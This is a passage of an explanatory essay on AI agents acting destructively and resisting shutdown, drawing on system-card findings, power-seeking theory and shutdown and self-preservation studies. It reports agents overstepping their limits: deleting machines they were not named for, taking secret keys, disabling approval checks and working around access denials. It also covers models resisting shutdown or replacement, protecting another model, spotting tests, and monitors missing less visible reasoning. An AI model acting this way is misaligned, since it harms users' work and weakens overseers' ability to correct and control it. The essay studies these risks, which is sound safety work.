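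The scale measures how much the user would object, not whether anyone could undo the act. An agent could get a 3 for deleting either the reports or the interviews without asking, although only the reports have a backup. Level 3 also includes acts that destroy nothing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for login tokens stored on a computer and copied them to another machine to get a failed job running.

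In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI put the rate of level-3 behavior at 0.01 percent for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored internal use of Sol. The company called the absolute rate low but advised people to supervise the model, especially on long programming jobs. That July, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their home folders.

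On the same 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns at level 3 or above (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent). If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A company that gave its agents 10,000 similar tasks a day would still see about six flags with Astra, compared with 13 or 14 with Sol.

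Rates of serious misbehavior can be compared safely only between models tested together. Sol's 0.135 percent is more than ten times GPT-5.5's 0.01 percent, but OpenAI warns that the severity levels changed between cards, and by September it was tracking 11 categories of misbehavior instead of six.

The monitor makes mistakes too. In an April test on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labeled level 3, 97.6 percent of the monitor's ratings were level 3 or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts, 69 percent were. When the researchers removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the level-3 cases at level 3 or higher, though it still rated 95 percent at level 2 or higher. Human reviewers mostly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they might miss a new kind of destructive act.

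None of the four level-3 examples that OpenAI published for Astra involves a deletion. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, altered a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code, and added users directly to a database after being denied access through the normal route. It also set up a helper that ran every hour with every available permission, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. That requirement could easily be restored, but until then the helper could take irreversible actions without approval.

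### Three machines the user had not named

The most detailed example of destruction in the GPT-5.6 card comes from monitoring OpenAI's internal use. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software and used over a network. The published summary calls them machines 1, 2 and 3.

Sol looked for the machines in one namespace, a section of the system with its own list of names, and couldn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped programs that were still running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project's files. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost. It stopped after the user objected.

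Git can restore committed work, but it may have no copy of uncommitted changes, and removing a worktree by force deletes those changes along with the folder. The summary doesn't establish what was on machine 6 or whether another copy existed, so it's unclear whether anything was permanently lost.

The failed search should have been enough to make Sol stop. Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, a request to delete three named machines assumes that those machines exist where the agent is looking. Sol had evidence that they didn't. They might have been in another namespace, or someone might already have deleted them. In either case, the user's permission didn't extend to three different machines. The programs running on those machines also suggested that somebody was using them.

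Sol's admission came too late to prevent the damage. A message such as "I can't find machines 1, 2 and 3" would have taken a few seconds of the user's time.

### Why agents go too far

OpenAI attributes most misbehavior in programming work to models being overeager to finish the task and assuming that they may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. The virtual machine case fits both descriptions, since Sol was looking for something to delete and nobody had told it to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone.

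These explanations partly redescribe the behavior. Calling an agent overeager because it did too much doesn't explain why it did too much. But some of the tests provide independent evidence for them.

The best evidence that agents read a missing rule as permission comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in the GPT-6 Astra card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Only the instructions changed, which suggests that Astra had treated silence as permission.

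This finding is of limited use to an administrator, who can easily write "do not delete the interviews" but cannot list every folder, machine and account that an agent should leave alone. Limiting what the agent's login can delete would protect the things the administrator forgot to mention.

The evidence for overeagerness comes more from how models respond to obstacles. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's extra level-3 actions came partly from its greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and saw stronger effects when instructions emphasized persistence. In a later test, models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs at maximum effort, compared with 19 percent for Astra. Most of these situations had low stakes, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how often persistence leads to serious damage.

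Persistence also makes an agent useful on long jobs. Users want an agent to keep trying after a program crashes but not after a permission check fails, so the agent has to tell the two apart.

Another cause is confusion about ownership. When OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking, it found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. An agent that treats a user's file as its own may delete it without asking. This is consistent with the harder file test, where models often failed to separate their own changes from the user's.

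Agents can also treat permission for one task as permission for the next. OpenAI tested this with dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, by giving them a series of related jobs whose limits changed without the user saying so. The monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6 percent of runs with five jobs between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. There were no severe violations. In a separate test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where somebody explicitly changed their permissions. An administrator who lets an agent delete old logs would therefore do well to tell it when that permission ends.

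### When a model notices the test

Tests are less informative if the model recognizes them. In the replayed sessions, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original recordings. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the 34 flags understate how often it would misbehave in real use.

OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This makes it unlikely that stated suspicion explains the improvement, but the check can't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

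GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The problem was worse in tests by Apollo Research, a safety organization that looks for deception in AI models. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way.

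Test awareness can also make the rates too high, because a model may delete files carelessly if it thinks they aren't real. But it could also mistake real files for simulated ones and delete those. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, but couldn't tell how much this affected the model's behavior. The institute also pointed to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

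Realistic simulations should make tests harder to recognize. OpenAI measures realism by showing a judge model the original session and the simulated one and asking which is real. For Astra, the judge picked the simulation as real 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. But even a convincing simulation can't show whether the real owner of a folder could have restored it after an agent deleted it, only that the agent tried to delete it.

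The monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that is harder to see. This matters most for acts that must be judged by the agent's intention, such as deleting a file that the agent knew somebody needed. It is less of a concern for openly destructive acts, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognize those from the tool calls alone.

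An agent with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. In one test, OpenAI gave dots misleading hints that encouraged inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behavior in 151 tasks. Even if those tasks were a fair sample of similar situations, an agent that fails nearly 2 percent of the time would complete all 151 without a failure about one time in 20.

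## Declining irreversible actions and preserving the agent's own options

An agent that leaves a folder alone gets the same score in OpenAI's tests whether it is protecting a colleague's work or has some other reason. The reason often hardly matters, because the colleague keeps the folder either way. It matters more when the agent declines to give up its own access to the server, which may protect only its own options.

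### Counting what each party can reach

The earlier calculation for the server covered three folders, each present or deleted, which gave 8 states. Adding the agent's access key, active or revoked, gives 16. Suppose the agent can delete folders and revoke its own key, but cannot restore a folder or issue a new key. The administrator can also delete folders, and can revoke or replace the agent's key at any time. There are no backups, and delay carries no penalty. The table shows the number of states each party could reach if the other did nothing.

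| Situation | States the agent can reach | States the administrator can reach | Agent's loss | Administrator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All folders present, agent's key active | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| All folders present, agent's key revoked | 1 | 16 | 15/16 | 0 |
| One folder deleted, agent's key active | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three folders deleted, agent's key active | 2 | 2 | 14/16 | 14/16 |

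Without a key, the agent can't change anything, so it can reach only the current state. The administrator loses nothing, because issuing a new key puts the server back as it was, whereas neither of them can recover a deleted folder.

These losses are relative reachability penalties, calculated separately for each party. If an agent's training penalizes it for losing its own reach, the penalty is about 0.94 for revoking the key and 0.5 for deleting the interviews. Given a choice between deleting a folder to free space and revoking its own key so that the administrator can take over, the agent would delete the folder. It would even delete all three folders, for a penalty of about 0.88, rather than revoke the key. A penalty meant to make the agent careful is enough to produce this result, even if nobody gives the agent a goal of staying in operation.

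Calculating the penalty from the administrator's reach would reverse the ranking, but the agent would then need to know what the administrator can do. For example, if the administrator has lost the login that issues keys, revoking the agent's key removes options for both of them.

### Why most goals favor keeping options open

An agent may have a reason to keep its options open even without such a penalty. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average reward that an agent could achieve from there across many possible goals:

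POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random, and *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can collect under *R* when it starts in *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

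Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With *n* such states, a perfectly patient agent has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1). The agent on the server therefore has a power of 16/17 (about 0.94) at the start, 8/9 (about 0.89) after it deletes one folder, and 1/2 after it revokes its key.

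Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most goals. They take a reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action. They prove two main results under different conditions:

- At any discount rate, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many of these versions as its alternative if its possible futures include a copy of the alternative's. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of futures.
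- For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, it is enough to compare the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent could settle. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither may overlap with the agent's remaining long-run options.

Shutdown usually puts the agent in a single state that it can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, it does better under most of the shuffled versions by settling in one of those.

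On the server, each of the 16 states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Revoking the key at once leads to a state that is best for only one reward function in 16, so for the other 15 the agent does better to leave the key active for now. But the key is revoked in eight of the 16 states, so for half of all reward functions the agent does best to revoke it eventually, after deleting whichever folders it wants gone. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will often delay revoking its key, not that it will always refuse to.

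This prediction depends on how the analyst describes shutdown. If the state recorded that the agent was off but not which folders remained, there would be nine states, and only one reward function in nine would favor ever switching off. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example, in which the final screen shows where everything was when the player died. They conclude that most reward functions favor not dying immediately.

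The same mathematics also predicts careful behavior. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it removes options. An agent could avoid its own shutdown for the same reason it spares the vase, so a record of careful behavior would not show whether it would let anyone turn it off.

### Whether this applies to language models

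Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Their theorems also assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, whereas an agent on a server sees only what its tools return. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved it. They give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

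Turner partly answers the objection about optimality by extending the results to many other decision procedures. Changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect any of these procedures toward different outcomes. Useful training methods often have this property because developers want to train the same kind of model for many tasks.

Being optimal for most goals does not make an action likely, however, because developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to a follow-up by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in training, however it ranks unfamiliar situations. Thorstad compares this to assuming that a person who has learned not to steal might well steal an albino snake because they have never seen one. Models apply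 what they learn to new situations, though imperfectly, so a model that has learned to honor requests to stop will probably honor some that it has never seen.

An agent can also prefer to keep running and still stop when someone asks. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something unpleasant off the street, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep its key and still give it up on request. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and the agent may also value doing what people ask. This reply assumes the agent cares about human preferences and understands them reasonably well. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe has to argue that those agents won't meet both conditions.

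### Penalizing losses and penalizing gains

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so an agent can make improvements without penalty. Attainable utility penalizes gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice is separate from the rest of each formula, so either measure could count losses alone or all changes.

Suppose the administrator is going to revoke the agent's key at five o'clock. If the agent does nothing, it will be able to reach only one state after five. If it blocks the revocation, it will still be able to reach all 16. A penalty on losses is then 0, because the agent can still reach the one state it could have reached by doing nothing. A penalty on all changes is 15/16, because the agent can reach 15 of the 16 states only by blocking the revocation.

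Turner counts gains because, if designers have given an agent the wrong goal, the agent must still be able to pursue the right one and the designers must still be able to correct the agent. A penalty on losses protects only the agent's ability to pursue the right goal. Turner's off-switch test had the same result as the one described earlier, and the agent that let itself be switched off gave up its reward for the task by doing so.

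The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future, as the earlier case of the agent with two chances to disable the switch showed. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, a comparison with one idle step produces a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would produce a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at Turner's discount factor of 0.996.

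Penalizing gains does not make an agent willing to revoke its own key. If the administrator asks it to, obeying reduces the number of states it can reach from 16 to one, while ignoring the request changes nothing. Both kinds of penalty therefore penalize the agent by 15/16 for obeying. This is partly deliberate, since Turner wants agents to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut themselves down. The administrator should revoke the key rather than rely on the agent to do it.

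Naiff and Goel describe another loophole. These penalties track only what the agent itself can do, so it could start a second agent that it doesn't control and let that one gain power. A penalty on losses still works, because starting a second agent doesn't restore what the first has lost, but a penalty on gains can fail. On the server, for example, the administrator might revoke the first agent's key at five o'clock without noticing that the second agent was still running with its own key.

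Turner does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents power-seeking. But the dissertation does clarify when an agent's own options are worth preserving. It considers an assistant that doesn't yet know what a person wants and has a probability *p* of finding out at each step. Until then, the best policy maximizes

(1 − *p*) × (average reward now) + *p* × (average value the assistant could achieve from here once it knows the goal).

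Both are averages over the goals the person might have. The assistant keeps its options open so it can use them for the person later, as a taxi driver without a passenger waits somewhere convenient for many possible trips. But the calculation assumes that the person can always tell the assistant what the goal is. Turner warns that an agent maximizing its own power might prevent this correction, or go where nobody can easily reach it. The agent's access to the server therefore gives the administrator an option only while the administrator can still redirect or remove the agent.

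Thorstad discusses a different approach, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents get the most reward when they choose each possible length equally often and do as well as they can within it. In small gridworlds, they learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices useful work. An agent that can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five still stops after two about half the time, however many coins it leaves behind.

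### Gaining power by removing other people's options

An agent can also protect its own options by destroying someone else's. Suppose the state includes a fifth feature, whether the administrator's login is active, which makes 32 states. As in the earlier example of a lockout that the agent can reverse, temporarily disabling the login leaves the agent able to reach every state it could before, but cuts the number the administrator can reach from 32 to one. Counting gains as well as losses doesn't help unless the forecast already includes the administrator trying to intervene.

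If the agent permanently deletes the administrator's login, it loses half its reach, because it can no longer get to any state in which the administrator has access. But if the administrator would otherwise revoke the agent's key for good, the agent would lose 31/32 of its reach if it left the login in place. An agent that wanted to keep as many of its options as possible would therefore delete the login. Deleting it is irreversible and destructive, so we can't assume that an agent seeking power will generally avoid such actions.

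Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. Their definition of power measures what one agent can achieve in its environment and does not compare this with what people can achieve.

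They also cite earlier experiments with empowerment, a measure of how strongly someone's actions can influence future states. Agents that minimized a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while those that maximized it became helpful. Measuring the user's options directly is therefore promising, although people sometimes want an option removed, as when an interviewee withdraws consent.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

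Declining to act doesn't always keep options open. Suppose the disk is full and the agent can make room to record tomorrow's nine o'clock interview only by deleting the logs tonight. There are four possible outcomes, since the logs may or may not exist and the group may or may not have the recording. Deleting the logs tonight leaves two of these outcomes possible, with or without the recording. Waiting until after nine also leaves two, with or without the logs, but the group has no recording in either.

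By this count, acting and waiting each remove half the outcomes. But a relative reachability penalty with inaction as its baseline is 1/4 for deleting the logs and 0 for missing the interview, because the baseline already includes the missed interview. An agent trained with this penalty would have no reason to avoid missing it. Reviewers can also overlook a missed deadline if they search the record of a run for harmful tool calls, since missing a deadline leaves no tool call.

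*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives agents seven office tasks, some with deadlines. In one, the agent has to submit a computing job in time. In another, it must hand in its analysis before the company retires the machine it is working on. Each task has an official way to finish and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid, and in some versions the official way is blocked.

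In one blocked version, a cloud service was about to be slowed down because its budget was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team's budget without the required approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. I prefer GPT-5.5's response because a manager who reads the report in time can still approve the transfer. If GPT-5.5 had said nothing, the deadline might have passed before anyone knew a decision was needed. But these tasks have no irreversible consequences outside the simulation, so they don't show how agents weigh the permanent losses that inaction can cause.

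### Tests in which models are told to stop

The best-known shutdown test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models math problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

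The researchers had told the models to solve the problems and given them no reason to think that stopping mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when they explained that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 percent when they told the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

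A team at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions, which put shutdown ahead of the task and explained exactly how to comply. Resistance fell to zero. It stayed there when the team also told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is when a drive for self-preservation should have been easiest to see.

These results suggest that most of the resistance came from conflicting instructions. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one task, that continuing did no significant harm, and that resistance persisted mainly in one model. The results are still worrying for anyone who runs an agent, because an administrator who needs to stop a job quickly may not have told the agent in advance that stopping takes priority over finishing. An agent that continues because its instructions are ambiguous can do as much damage as one that continues in order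 to preserve itself.

Simpler tests ask a model to choose between continuing and stopping. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses such choices to test whether researchers can make a small model more likely to accept shutdown. The paper treats a choice to continue as self-preservation-like behavior within the test, but not as proof of a motive.

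An agent may also protect the options of another AI system. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and that all seven acted to preserve the other model. A test that compares only the agent's interests with those of humans would miss this behavior.

### Why an agent might decline

Suppose the administrator asks the agent to delete an account permanently, and the agent doesn't do it. At least five explanations are possible, and each implies something different about what would change the agent's behavior.

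| Explanation | What should make the agent go ahead |
|---|---|
| Its training taught it to confirm important actions | A clear confirmation, whoever owns the account |
| It doubts that the request is genuine or authorized | Better evidence of who sent the request and what they may approve |
| It can't carry out the request, or doesn't know how | A working tool and clear instructions |
| It needs the account to finish another task | Finishing that task first, or no longer having to |
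| It is preserving itself | Choosing someone else's account, with everything else the same |

More than one explanation may apply, and the agent's stated reasons are weak evidence. An agent trained to ask for confirmation might say it doubts the request, because doubt is a natural way to explain a question. Incapacity is easy to overlook because an agent whose tool has failed may describe the failure as caution.

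### A test that separates the explanations

A better test would keep the request's authority and the harm fixed and change only whose options are lost. The same verified administrator would ask the agent to delete its own account in one version, another AI agent's account in a second, and a human colleague's account in a third. The agent would use the same tool each time, and each deletion would destroy the same amount of saved work and interrupt the same amount of future work. The agent would already have finished its tasks, so it would not need its own account to complete them.

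If a confirmation habit explains the refusals, the agent should ask for confirmation about as often in every version, and go ahead once someone confirms. Doubts about authority should also affect all three versions equally, and should ease with better proof of permission. A practice deletion of an empty account would show whether the agent can use the tool. If the agent declined more often when the account was its own, this would be evidence that it gives its own options special weight. If it protected the other AI agent's account just as often, that would suggest a broader tendency to protect AI systems.

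Detecting small differences would take many runs. If an agent refused to delete a colleague's account 10 percent of the time and its own 20 percent of the time, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Even a clear difference would not prove that the agent wants to survive. A human administrator would also hesitate before deleting the account they were logged in with, because people learn not to lock themselves out. The agent may have learned the same habit from human-written text.

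No published study seems to have run this test with irreversible tool calls. The closest, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the proposed replacement scored higher on average on standard benchmarks, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times.

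The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model chose to keep the current system when playing that system, but to replace it when playing the candidate. The rate exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. A model that answered at random would score 25 percent, but it would choose the other system in both roles just as often, which the tested models very rarely did.

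Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as neutral outsiders. The neutral answers agreed consistently with those given in the role of the candidate, but for the models with the highest rates, the neutral answers agreed little or not at all with those given in the role of the current system. This suggests that the bias came mainly from resisting replacement, though it doesn't fully rule out that the models were arguing for whichever side they had been assigned. Researchers could check this by asking a model to represent a current system other than itself.

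Other results from the study fit both explanations. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system reduced the rate for Qwen3-30B from 76.6 to 67.9 percent without extended reasoning, and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent with it. Telling the model to accept replacement reduced the rates further, to 32.1 and 3.2 percent. A self-preserving model might resist less if it treated the successor as a continuation of itself, but a model playing a role would also change its argument when the role changed.

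A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and the models' real names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores, as its replacement at least half the time. An agent like this would probably give up its key without resistance, but it might also do so when the request made no sense.

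Migliarini and colleagues asked for recommendations, and recommending against an upgrade doesn't prevent anyone from making it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested what agents did by running ten models on eight versions of each of seven tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

In the study's most relevant comparison, the shortcut was always allowed but only sometimes useful. Agents took it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped with the task and in less than 1 percent when it didn't. Blocking the official way to finish increased its use from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs, even though the rules still forbade it in those runs. Adding existential language to the instructions made almost no difference.

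In these tests, agents seldom took extra money, access or running time unless it helped them finish their work. Likewise, they may refuse to give up access only when they need it for their work. To find out, researchers could repeat the account test with the agent's task still unfinished. If the agent refused to delete its own account only in that version, it would be keeping the account to finish the task.
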